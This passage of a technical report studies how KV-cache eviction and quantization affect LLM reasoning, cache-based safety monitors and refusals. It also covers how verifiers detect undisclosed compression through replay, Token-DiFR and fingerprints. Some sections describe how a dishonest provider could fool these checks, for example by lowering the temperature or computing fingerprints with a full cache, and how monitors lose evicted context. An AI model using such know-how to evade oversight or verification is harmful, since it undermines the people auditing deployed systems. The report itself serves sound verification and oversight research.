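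This makes a full-cache replay harder to interpret. If the replay gives a different answer from the log, eviction may have caused the difference, but the logged answer could be the better one. The theory also assumes that the rule removes a larger share of the attention on distractors than of the attention on useful tokens. That assumption fails when the rule removes an instruction the model needs later.

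### Facts the model states only once

Long reasoning can still work after many of its tokens are deleted, because models repeat themselves. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how little information about tokens an eviction rule needs. Its rule always keeps the prompt and evicts other tokens at random, choosing separately in each attention head. The rule matched the strongest competing rule on most tasks while keeping roughly a quarter of a typical reasoning trace.

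Protecting the prompt accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 4B on MATH-500, in percent, with a budget of 1,024 entries per head. With the full cache, accuracy was 93.9%.

| Eviction rule | Prompt not protected | Prompt protected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 |
| Recent tokens only | 24.6 | 84.3 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 |

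Protecting the prompt barely helped R-KV because it had already kept most of the prompt. This protection wouldn't cover tool results that arrive while the model works.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many heads need to keep a fact for the model to recall it. They inserted a statement such as "Let zq = 4729" into real reasoning traces, 1,536 tokens before a question about it, and controlled which of the eight KV heads in each layer kept the statement's cache entries. The model gave the right value in 3 percent of trials when only the best head kept them, 1 percent when only the second-best did, 60 percent when both did, 83 percent with three heads, and 99 percent with all eight.

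To determine whether the model could use a sentence, an auditor would therefore have to know how the heads work together, as well as which tokens survive in each head.

Some facts appear only once. In another test, the researchers stated a passcode, let the server evict entries 57 times, and then asked for it. The model could reproduce it in these shares of the trials:

| Eviction rule | Passcode reproduced |
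|---|---|
| R-KV | 83.6% |
| Value-aware eviction | 34.4% |
| TriAttention | 1.6% |
| SnapKV | 0.4% |
| Random | 0.0% |

Random deletion fails here because an entry is unlikely to survive every round. If each round deleted a tenth of the entries, a particular entry would have a 0.9⁵⁷ chance, or about 0.25 percent, of surviving all 57 rounds. TriAttention predicts future attention from the positions and sizes of keys. It also lost the passcode almost every time, although it was the strongest competitor on the reasoning tasks. R-KV probably did well because it favours keys that are unlike the others.

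Wang and colleagues say that reasoning traces seldom depend on a fact that the model never repeats. That may be true of the mathematics, science and programming problems they tested. But during a long office task, a model might note once that a customer had asked not to be emailed and not mention it again for thousands of tokens. Good scores on mathematics are weak evidence that such a note would survive.

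### Right answers with unsupported explanations

Ai and colleagues describe their study as the first to measure the faithfulness of reasoning under cache compression. They first had Qwen3 8B write its reasoning with a full cache. They then gave the model the same question and reasoning, compressed the cached reasoning to 256 tokens while leaving the question intact, and had the model write its final answer. Every compression method started from the same text, so differences in the answers came from the cache rather than the quality of the reasoning.

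On 90 problems from the AIME, the median reasoning was 11,850 tokens long, so the eviction rules kept only about 2 percent of it. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how often a correct answer came with an invalid or incomplete explanation. A language model judged the explanations, and a person agreed with its judgments on 94.6 percent of 400 answers. In another test, the researchers inserted a wrong answer into the reasoning and measured how often the final answer stayed the same. The results are given as percentages.

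| Cache | Correct answers | Correct answers with a flawed explanation | Answer unchanged by the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 67.4 | 4.5 | 90.7 |
| SnapKV | 50.0 | 65.5 | 61.6 |
| R-KV | 49.6 | 58.7 | 57.7 |
| TOVA | 33.3 | 53.4 | 37.8 |
| StreamingLLM | 20.0 | 23.5 | 22.8 |

Under SnapKV, the model still got half of the problems right, but about two thirds of its correct answers had flawed explanations. This is probably because the end of a chain often states the result, which the model can copy from a few surviving tokens, while a full derivation needs many steps from all over the chain. Ai and colleagues found that 94 percent of the flawed explanations under SnapKV started from the answer and built a justification around it, compared with 58 percent of those under the full cache.

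To check that compression had caused the flaws, they separately examined the problems where the full and compressed caches led to the same correct answer and the full-cache explanation was sound. SnapKV introduced flaws into the explanation in 64.8 percent of these cases, and 2-bit KIVI did so in 4.2 percent.

A log from such a run would contain valid reasoning, then an explanation that didn't follow from it. An overseer might conclude that the model was hiding how it had reached its answer, even though the model could no longer attend to most of that reasoning.

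The result for KIVI suggests that keeping rough copies of all the tokens is better for explanations than keeping exact copies of a few. But Ai and colleagues overstate the result when they say that KIVI stayed close to the full cache on every measure. On difficult science questions, the share of correct answers with flawed explanations rose from 42.3 to 55.5 percent. On RULER's long documents, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 64.3 percent.

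The test with inserted errors is harder to interpret. SnapKV changed many answers on the AIME, but the model adopted the inserted wrong answer in only 2.2 percent of cases, so most of the changes look like general instability. A stable answer also may not be a sign of faithful reasoning, because a model whose answers didn't depend on its written reasoning would keep its answer when someone inserted an error there.

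In ordinary use, the server compresses the cache while the model is still reasoning. Ai and colleagues tested this with a larger budget of 2,048 tokens. On the 30 AIME problems from 2026, accuracy fell from 56.7 percent with the full cache to 26.7 percent with SnapKV, but none of SnapKV's eight correct answers had a flawed explanation. On the science questions, 25.3 percent of SnapKV's correct answers had flawed explanations, compared with 23.7 percent for the full cache. The rates for two other rules, HeadKV and AdaKV, were 31.1 and 29.2 percent.

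The large gap between answers and explanations comes mainly from the replay experiment, where the model received a finished chain and then lost most of it. When the model had to reason with a limited cache from the start, it mostly failed to find the answer. The budgets differed, so the comparison is inexact, but the study gives an operator little reason to expect that two thirds of a deployed model's correct answers will have bad explanations.

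Ai and colleagues also didn't test whether someone reading the chain can catch a misbehaving model. No published study appears to measure this under either eviction or quantization. It remains unknown whether compression makes bad intentions harder to spot or mainly produces false alarms, like the apparent disregard for the backup in the maintenance example.

### Monitors that use a compressed cache

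Some monitors use the served model's own cache instead of reading the text separately, which saves a second pass over the conversation. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a harmful-content detector that runs short pieces of text on top of the stored keys and values. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a 29-token classification instruction after the user's message. A probe (a small classifier) reads the model's internal state at the end of that instruction, and the server then restores the cache so the instruction doesn't affect the reply.

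A monitor like this lacks any information missing from the cache. If a user explained a harmful purpose in an early message and the server has since evicted it, the probe would have to judge the latest message without that explanation, while a monitor that read the log would still have it. Quantization might also cause errors, because a probe trained on full-precision activations would receive slightly different ones.

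These are predictions based on how the monitors work, and no published study appears to have tested a monitor on an evicted or quantized cache. The closest evidence comes from *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studied language models that judge several candidate answers together. When the system saved time by reusing keys and values computed separately for each candidate, the judge's decisions didn't reliably match those it made after processing the whole prompt normally. The prompt still contained all the text, but the cached entries for each candidate contained no information about the others.

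A monitor that reads the log with a separate model has its own cache, which an operator might also compress to save memory. The monitor's prompt would often consist of instructions followed by a very long transcript. StreamingLLM would keep the end of the transcript and evict most of the instructions about what to look for.

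## Cache compression in deployed systems

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the compression, often with harsh settings to make its effects visible, whereas in everyday use the operator chooses it. For open-weight models, the serving software's documentation lists the options an operator can switch on, and lower precision is much easier to switch on than token eviction.

### Quantized caches in serving software

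Three widely used serving programs can store a quantized cache: vLLM, SGLang (another open-source project) and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

| Program | Default cache format | Compressed formats on offer |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | The model's own, but FP8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 | FP8, 4-bit floating point, TurboQuant |
| SGLang | The model's own | FP8, 4-bit floating point (experimental) |
| TensorRT-LLM | Taken from the model's configuration | FP8, 4-bit floating point |

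By default, vLLM and SGLang store the cache in the model's own format, which is usually 16-bit, so it normally stays at full precision unless the operator chooses another format. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception in vLLM, where the operator has to request 16 bits. This report takes the TensorRT-LLM default from a third-party copy of the documentation page *KV cache*. NVIDIA's *Quantization* says operators can enable an FP8 cache even for checkpoints (published sets of weights) that don't enable it by default, which implies that some do. Someone who downloads one of those and changes no settings would get a quantized cache without choosing it.

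Two servers with an "FP8 cache" can compute attention differently. According to vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache*, a server that uses FlashAttention 3 also rounds the queries and does the attention arithmetic in 8 bits. On AWS's Trainium chips, vLLM stores keys and values in 8 bits but does the arithmetic in 16 bits. The operator can leave every scaling factor at 1.0, estimate the factors from random tokens, or calibrate them on real text, which vLLM recommends. The operator can also exempt some layers from quantization.

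It is harder to find out how many operators use these options. NVIDIA describes FP8 caches as "well utilized in production", but this is a vendor's general remark and not a count of deployments.

Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, go further and call FP8 ready to be the default starting point for many long-context deployments. On an H100, FP8 let Llama 3.1 8B produce 14.9 percent more tokens per second under load. The accuracy of two Qwen models on reasoning tests changed by at most about 2 points, even with all scaling factors left at 1.0. On a long-context retrieval test, Llama 3.3 70B kept 97 to 98 percent of its overall score at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 94 to 98 percent at up to 256,000. Kimi-K2.5 did slightly worse at every length. None of the tests measured refusals, which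 an FP8 cache in vLLM had weakened in Qwen2.5 7B.

The evidence for 4-bit caches is more mixed. SGLang's *Quantized KV cache* gives preliminary accuracy figures for three large models. The table lists them as percentages for 16-bit, FP8 and 4-bit caches, in that order.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 91.7 / 91.8 / 91.9 | 70.1 / 69.0 / 67.8 | 77.3 / 73.3 / 60.0 |
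| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 / 91.5 / 91.2 | 77.1 / 77.0 / 72.7 | 50.7 / 49.3 / 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6 / 91.6 / 91.5 | 50.8 / 54.3 / 32.0 | 75.3 / 76.7 / 35.3 |

SGLang's documentation describes the two largest models as staying close to full accuracy with a 4-bit cache, especially on simpler tests. They did so on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but lost 17 and 11 points on the AIME. An operator who tested the 4-bit cache only on GSM8K would have noticed nothing wrong with any of the three models, even though one of them lost more than half its AIME score.

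NVIDIA claims that its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, reduces accuracy by less than 1 percent on tests of code, knowledge and long documents. NVFP4 is more precise than the format used for SGLang's figures, which may explain part of the difference, but NVIDIA also names no competition mathematics tests.

vLLM can go lower still. Its vLLM documentation for TurboQuant gives default settings of 3 bits for keys and 4 for values. Experiments with simpler quantizers favoured giving the extra bit to the keys, though TurboQuant's rotation may make this matter less.

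### A retrieval failure that left the transcript unchanged

Kübler and colleagues also found a serious fault with FP8 caches on Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, the generation that includes the H100. When they asked a model to retrieve a piece of information hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, its accuracy fell from 91 percent with a 16-bit cache to 13 percent with an FP8 cache, although the prompt was the same and every token still had a cache entry.

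The low accuracy came from imprecise addition. To compute a head's output, the accelerator adds up one weighted value per token, or 128,000 values for a context of 128,000 tokens. Hopper's FP8 circuits are supposed to keep the running total in 32 bits, but they actually keep it less precisely, and over so many additions the errors became large. Kübler and colleagues changed the software to move partial sums regularly into a true 32-bit register, which raised accuracy to 89 percent with the cache still in FP8.

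Rounding the stored entries therefore accounted for little of the loss, and an auditor could not have found the fault even with an exact copy of the cache. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators don't have this problem. Kübler and colleagues found the fault in stress tests, which don't show that any user got a wrong answer. But vLLM had offered the FP8 option for some time before the fix, and anyone who used the affected software on such long prompts could have run into it.

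No operator appears to have published a case where it traced a deployed model's answer to evicted or quantized cache entries. Chat applications can cause similar symptoms when they cut or summarise old messages before sending them to the model, but in that case the original text is missing from the model's input. The user's copy of the conversation would still look complete, but a log of what the server received would lack the original messages.

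### Windows and compressed entries built into models

Some released models limit attention by design. Kübler and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, combines layers that attend to the whole context with layers whose window covers only the last 128 tokens. In Google's gemma-4-E2B, three out of four layers have a window of 512 tokens. Many system prompts are longer than these windows, so the layers with windows soon lose direct access to them.

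DeepSeek-V2 keeps a cache entry for every token but compresses each one. Singh explains that each layer stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token, plus 64 numbers that carry the position, in place of separate keys and values for every head. With 60 layers and 2 bytes per number, that is 69,120 bytes per token, about half what Llama 3.1 8B needs, although DeepSeek-V2 is a far larger model. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with these vectors, so they do not replace a fuller cache that it learned to use.

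The newer DeepSeek-V4.1 also has a sliding-window cache, but by default vLLM leaves the window's entries out of its prompt cache. When a later request reuses the stored prefix, vLLM rebuilds those entries by running the last window of text through the model again. This wouldn't reproduce the original entries exactly in an ordinary stack of window layers, because information from before the window also reaches them, layer by layer. vLLM allows the shortcut only for models that support it.

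A built-in window is part of the model wherever it runs, so a developer who measures gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate does so with the windows in place. An operator may later choose a cache format that no test covered, and two companies hosting the same weights may choose different formats. The FP8 default for DeepSeek-V3.2 is an intermediate case because it comes with the serving software. A published test result includes its effect only if the tester used the same format.

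### Why token eviction is harder to deploy

vLLM's cache configuration has settings for precision, memory blocks, prompt caching and moving entries to the computer's main memory, but none for deleting individual tokens by importance. SGLang has an "eviction policy", which by default removes the least recently used stored prefixes. That is prompt-cache expiry, not token eviction.

*KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen et al., NVIDIA Research, 2026) describes two obstacles to evicting tokens in production. The first is that FlashAttention doesn't store the attention scores that eviction rules such as H2O need. The original H2O software gets these scores by not using FlashAttention, a tradeoff few operators would accept. SnapKV is less affected because it needs only the scores from the end of the prompt.

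The second obstacle is how servers manage memory. vLLM and similar programs divide memory into blocks that each hold the entries for, say, 16 tokens, and they can free a block only when it is empty. Operators have good reason to keep this system. Singh cites measurements in which it wasted less than 4 percent of cache memory, while older methods wasted 60 to 80 percent.

Eviction leaves gaps within memory blocks, but a server can free a block only when every token in it is gone. In the example from Mao and colleagues, a server deletes 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, and the 1,600 survivors are spread over about 1,000 blocks. They conclude that the server recovers almost no memory, which is slightly too pessimistic for blocks of 16 tokens. If each token has an independent 10 percent chance of surviving, a block is empty with probability 0.9¹⁶, so the server would free about 19 percent of the memory.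 But the default block size in vLLM's configuration is now 64 tokens, and at that size the server would free only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 percent.

StreamingLLM largely avoids both obstacles because it needs no scores and its window moves steadily forward, emptying whole blocks one after another. This makes it the easiest rule to deploy, but it was also one of the two rules under which system prompts were most likely to leak in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

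Quest keeps the full cache and selects, at each step, which blocks the current query attends to, which saves time but no memory. Singh calls this selection reversible because a token skipped at one step is still available at the next.

### Two attempts to make eviction work

Mao and colleagues propose an eviction method, TriAttention, which needs no attention scores. About every 128 tokens, it moves the remaining entries together so that whole blocks become empty. It can either slide all the remaining entries forward in order or move the newest ones into the gaps. In a small example with four evicted tokens, sliding takes 18 copies and filling the gaps takes 3. However, filling the gaps leaves the entries out of order, so the software has to track their positions separately.

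With 2,048 cache entries, a model using TriAttention solved 32.9 percent of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 40.8 percent with the full cache and 17.5 percent with R-KV. With 3,072 entries, TriAttention matched the full cache's score, ran 2.5 times as fast and used less than a tenth of the cache memory. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the match is probably partly luck. On MATH-500, with 512 entries, accuracy fell from 69.6 to 56.0 percent. TriAttention also did badly in Wang and colleagues' passcode test.

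Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vToken*, leave the choice of tokens to an existing rule and deal only with memory. Their system, a research prototype built on vLLM, works like this:

1. It keeps a table with one row per token, which gives the token's location in memory and whether it is still in use.
2. When a rule such as H2O evicts a token, the system marks the row. Attention skips that token from then on, but its block stays where it is.
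3. When free memory runs low and at least a quarter of the space in the allocated blocks is wasted, the system copies the survivors from sparsely filled blocks into new ones and frees the old blocks.
4. It updates the table, and the next attention step waits until any copies it needs are finished.

In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the server had 5,427 blocks of cache memory. Each long request took 1,020 blocks with a full cache, so five requests fitted. H2O discarded half of each request's cached tokens, leaving 512 blocks' worth, but still only five requests fitted because the remaining tokens weren't repacked. With vToken, eight fitted. With about twice the memory, vToken raised the number from 11 to 22.

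Gao and colleagues also report up to 1.37 times the throughput of eviction without repacking, a comparison that leaves out the full cache. The generated text was nearly the same with and without repacking, which shows that moving the entries did no harm but not that eviction was harmless. The first obstacle also remains, since a rule that needs attention scores must still get them from the software that computes attention.

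Two features of vToken would matter to someone reading the logs. It doesn't move blocks that several requests share, so evicting tokens from a shared system prompt would free no memory, and an operator would have little reason to do it. Gao and colleagues also recommend ordinary serving with a full cache whenever there is enough memory. An operator who followed this advice might serve the same conversation with a full cache when traffic is low and a reduced one when traffic is high.

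TriAttention and vToken show that token eviction in a modern server is feasible. They aren't evidence that any provider uses it.

### What providers of closed models disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft document their prompt caches, which affect what customers pay. But none appears to disclose how many bits its closed models' caches use, whether any layers have a sliding window, or whether the servers evict tokens during a conversation. This isn't evidence that they compress their caches, because a company that kept every entry at 16 bits would have the same commercial reasons not to describe its servers. Open models don't provide the missing details either. For example, the 128-token windows in gpt-oss-20b don't show how OpenAI built or serves its closed models.

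## Checking from outside how a response was computed

A server can estimate its own cache error with certificates like Xie and Alanwar's, but an outsider has only the log, and providers of closed models disclose little about their caches. Anyone with the model's weights can still recompute a logged response and compare, most simply by replaying it with a full cache.

### What a full-cache replay shows

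The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged response to the model as one input. The model can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill, and returns its next-token scores for every position in the response. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that parallel processing often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating them one by one.

These scores tell the verifier what a model with a full cache would probably have written at each point.

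Investigators often also want to know why a model gave an answer, so they may examine its attention weights during the replay or apply a probe to its internal state, but the results can mislead them. In the database maintenance example, the server had deleted the sentence "Tuesday is out" before the model chose Tuesday, and a full-cache replay restores it. Several heads might now give the sentence a lot of attention, and a probe might indicate that the model represents Tuesday as ruled out. An investigator could conclude that the model chose Tuesday despite representing the conflict. In the original run, those heads couldn't attend to the sentence, so the replay's attention map wouldn't show how the model chose Tuesday.

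The logged response also distorts the replay, because a model with a full cache is processing words that a model with a partial cache wrote. The replay model may detect a contradiction between "Tuesday is out" and "I'll schedule it for Tuesday" that the original model could not detect. A probe for inconsistency or deception could respond to that detection.

Replaying a response generated with a quantized cache causes a milder version of the problem. Every token was available in the original run, but the replay may give some of them quite different attention weights. An investigator therefore needs to know the state of the original cache before treating the replay's attention maps as an explanation of the response.

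### Why an honest replay doesn't match exactly

Even if the provider used a full cache, a replay rarely reproduces the provider's calculations exactly. As with cached and uncached runs, the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

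The order depends on the accelerator, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, other users' requests can also affect which ones a token uses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, although it always chose the most probable token.

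Qin and colleagues measured how a replay's next-token scores would differ from the originals. They generated text with Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM at its default settings, then recomputed the scores by processing the finished text in parallel on the same type of accelerator. The two sets of scores were identical to the last bit at only 53 of 384 positions for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 of 384 for Gemma 3 4B.

Most of these differences are too small to change which token the model chooses, but some do change it. If the verifier then lets the model continue from its own choice, the two texts can diverge because of a trivial difference. Replaying the logged tokens avoids this, because it compares the choices at each position after the same preceding text. The verifier still has to decide whether the remaining disagreements are larger than the noise expected if the response was computed as claimed.

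### Token-DiFR

Servers usually add some randomness when they choose a token, which makes the comparison harder. If "send" and "wait" are about equally probable, either word in the log is consistent with an honest run. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this freedom by reproducing the random numbers. Their method, Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), works with the sampling procedure in vLLM and most other modern serving software:

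1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and a seed, which is the starting number for a random number generator.
2. The provider generates the response in the usual way. For each possible next token, the server adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature (a setting for the amount of randomness), to the model's score. It then picks the token with the highest total.
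3. The verifier replays the prompt and the response through a trusted copy of the model and obtains its own scores at every position.
4. The verifier uses the seed to generate the same random numbers, adds them to these scores, and finds the token it would have picked.
5. It subtracts the total of the token in the response from the total of its own token. This margin is zero if the two tokens are the same.
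6. It averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with those of servers known to be honest.

In this example, the temperature is 1 and the numbers are invented:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| send | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| delete | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The verifier would pick "wait". If the response has "send" instead, the margin is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "delete", the margin is 4.2, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps very large margins so that a few rare tokens don't dominate the average.

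Without the seed, the verifier can still measure how improbable the logged tokens are on average. Detecting quantization this way takes about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check by lowering the temperature, which makes the sampled tokens more probable and can offset the effect of a quantized cache. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature with an FP8 cache, a detector based on average improbability did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

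### How much text it takes to detect an FP8 cache

On Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to reliably distinguish an FP8 cache from the noise of honest inference, and 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

It needs this many because an FP8 cache changes few tokens. The verifier chose the same token as an honest server about 99 percent of the time, and the same token as a server with an FP8 cache about 97 percent of the time. The disagreements were also larger with the FP8 cache, where one token in a thousand had a margin above 1.11, compared with 0.12 for an honest server.

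A verifier can therefore find out that a provider generally uses an FP8 cache, but usually can't tell whether a particular short answer was generated with one. The responses in these tests had at most 512 tokens, so the results don't cover very long conversations, where operators have the most reason to compress the cache.

Differences in hardware made detection harder for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The next table gives results when the honest servers ran vLLM on Nvidia A100 and H200 accelerators. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

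| Tokens examined | FP8 cache | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The verifier could detect all the changes tested from a few thousand tokens when it used the same accelerator and software as the provider. But an honest server running Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM had an average margin of 0.06, three times that of the FP8 cache. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results. When they included those runs among the honest servers, the FP8 cache became difficult to distinguish from an honest server.

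This exclusion is defensible, since a user may reasonably care about a difference that large whatever its cause. But it leaves a verifier to choose how much variation to accept. To simplify that choice, Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of an FP8 cache and treating anything smaller as noise. That threshold doesn't suit someone who wants to know whether the cache was compressed, because the check would accept FP8 caches by design.

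### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A token gives Token-DiFR little information when the provider and verifier agree on it, so Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compares the model's internal vectors. While generating, the provider takes the vector for a token, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, for example of 8 numbers. During a replay, the verifier does the same with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two short vectors. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large distance indicates that the original vectors differed too.

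A method that uses fingerprints saved by the provider during generation detected an FP8 cache on Llama 3.1 8B with about 4 tokens. On the noisier Qwen3 model, it needed up to 16 to 20. The method can check a single answer and doesn't require the sampling seed, but an investigator can't apply it to a log without saved fingerprints.

A dishonest provider could also generate a response with a compressed cache, then compute the fingerprints in one pass with a full cache. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating with a cheaper model would be pointless, because the provider would still have to run the correct model to get valid fingerprints. That argument is weaker for cache compression, because the extra pass would be fairly quick and the provider would still save memory while generating the response, which takes much longer. Checking the tokens with Token-DiFR as well would make the compression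 harder to hide.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier fingerprint. Once every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal vector and encodes them in 258 bytes. In the paper's tests, it always detected when a different model had been used, and it distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It also detected hidden additions to the prompt, even a short instruction to praise tacos, so it could help an investigator who suspects that a system message is missing from the log.

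Ong and colleagues didn't test whether TOPLOC can distinguish between kinds of cache compression. In preliminary experiments, the difference between FP8 and 16-bit inference was small, and they suggest that reliable detection may require identical hardware and attention software. Karvonen and colleagues later adapted TOPLOC's fingerprint to detect FP8 caches. The adapted version worked on Llama 3.1 8B with matched hardware, but it needed about twice as much data as their own method.

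### Would these checks detect eviction?

Karvonen and colleagues tested quantized caches, quantized weights, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs, but not token eviction.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Token-DiFR could detect cache eviction. In *VeriCache*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models draft 30 tokens at a time with an eviction rule that kept a quarter of the cache, then checked the drafts against the full cache. On average, the first 19 tokens of a draft matched for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the first 23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If the mismatches were spread evenly, about 2 to 3 percent of tokens differed between the two caches. That is similar to the 3 percent that Karvonen and colleagues measured with an FP8 cache, though on different models and with different sampling.

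But eviction damage may not be spread evenly. If a server evicts an instruction that matters only once in a long conversation, the model may write thousands of tokens as it would have with a full cache and then take one wrong action. Averaging the margins would hide that error. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated bug that occasionally picked one of the two most probable tokens at random. Their standard average missed the bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score based only on the most extreme margins detected it with 10,000 tokens. An investigator who already suspects a particular answer could look directly at the margins for that answer.

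A verifier also can't tell from a large margin alone what caused it. To attribute the difference to eviction, the verifier would have to replay the text with the suspected rule and check whether the result matches the log better than other explanations do.

### Five providers of the same model

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a seed. They replayed about half a million tokens per company and compared the margins with those from four configurations on their own servers.

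Groq's results fell between those of a full-precision configuration and one with an FP8 cache, consistent with the nearly full precision it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised FP8 weights, and its results were close to those of a model with FP8 weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher margins. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the template and prompt from other causes, and they warn that a higher margin doesn't mean a worse model.

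Other comparisons have found differences between vendors that users could notice. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's tests of vendors serving its Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors' tool use was only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that kept its servers from choosing the most probable tokens and went undetected for weeks. The bug put Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English prompts. Because it affected token selection rather than the cache, strange output alone is weak evidence of a compressed cache.

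Spot checks can also miss requests that are served without a full cache. A provider could pass a test like the one in November by using a full cache only for requests at temperature zero. A provider could also pass without intending to deceive. Gao and colleagues recommend evicting tokens only when memory runs short, so a verifier who tested a server that did this at a quiet time would find a full cache.

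### What these checks require

To run Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR or TOPLOC, a verifier needs the model's weights, a reference configuration and the complete input, including any hidden system message. Token-DiFR also needs the seed and the sampling procedure, except at temperature zero. Only the developer or someone else with access to the weights can check a closed model. Users can check an open-weight model themselves. Each response needs only one replay pass, so checking a random sample takes little compute.

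A cryptographic proof could give a much stronger guarantee than a statistical comparison, but it is far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check it.

### Drafting with a compressed cache and checking with a full one

A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the compressed cache only for drafts. VeriCache, the system that Yao and colleagues built on vLLM, does this as follows:

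1. The model drafts a run of tokens, typically 20 to 50, with the compressed cache.
2. The server loads the full cache from ordinary computer memory into the accelerator.
3. The model processes all the drafted tokens in parallel with the full cache and determines which token it would have chosen at each position.
4. The server accepts the draft up to the first disagreement, replaces that token with the full-cache choice, and discards the rest.
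5. The model starts the next draft from there.

If the model drafts "Traffic is lowest on Tuesday night, so I'll schedule it for Tuesday" but "Wednesday" is the more probable last word with the full cache, the user sees "Wednesday". When the model always chooses the most probable token, the final text is the same as with a full cache, apart from differences caused by hardware noise. With random sampling, the method can preserve the full-cache probabilities but won't necessarily produce the same text.

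This correction matters because small differences compound. Yao and colleagues found that with a quarter of the cache kept, each token in a response generated with the full cache retained about 98 percent of its original probability on average. Over 250 tokens, the probability of the whole response falls to about 0.3 percent of its original value. Many other responses could be equally good, but code and tool calls leave less room for variation. In a test of function calls, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with eviction alone reached only about 31 percent of its full-cache accuracy, even at the mildest compression tested.

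The checking step is effectively a full-cache replay that the server runs before it releases the text. A later replay would therefore repeat a computation that the server actually ran, at least for the tokens in the final response.

With a fifth of the entries kept for drafting, VeriCache generated text 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as full-cache serving on long contexts. In the best cases, including some with an additional small drafting model, it was about four times as fast. The gain was smaller when the accelerator had plenty of free memory, at 1.6 times full-cache speed in the least favourable case. The server still has to store the full cache in ordinary memory or on disk, so an operator who wants to reduce total memory, not just accelerator memory, would get no benefit. Moving the cache also takes time. In one example from the paper, each check transfers 4 GB in about 80 milliseconds, though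 the server can do this while it drafts tokens for other requests.

### Engines that reproduce every bit

Deterministic engines make replay exact. Vosti, the verified engine from Qin and colleagues, performs the arithmetic for a given token in the same order however busy the server is. A verifier with the same configuration should get the same next-token scores to the last bit, so a single mismatch would show that the provider hadn't followed the agreed procedure. In tests on seven models, Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

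vLLM and SGLang also offer modes intended to make results reproducible. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison in the same tests. On Gemma 3 4B, with one of its two attention programs, the scores from generation and from parallel processing matched at only 5 of 384 positions. SGLang's mode matched at 3 of 384 on both models with one attention program, because that program uses different calculations in the two phases. An investigator therefore can't assume that a "deterministic" mode makes replay exact.

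Determinism also doesn't guarantee a full cache, since a server could evict the same tokens every time and still give repeatable results. Vosti rules out such eviction because its cache must always match a fresh computation from the whole text.

In a simulated series of long sessions, Vosti was faster than vLLM's reproducible modes but slower than the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang. Its guarantee covers one fixed configuration, so results may differ if the verifier uses a different accelerator, compiler or number format. Qin and colleagues also point out that determinism doesn't ensure useful output, since a deterministic engine could give the same useless answer every time.

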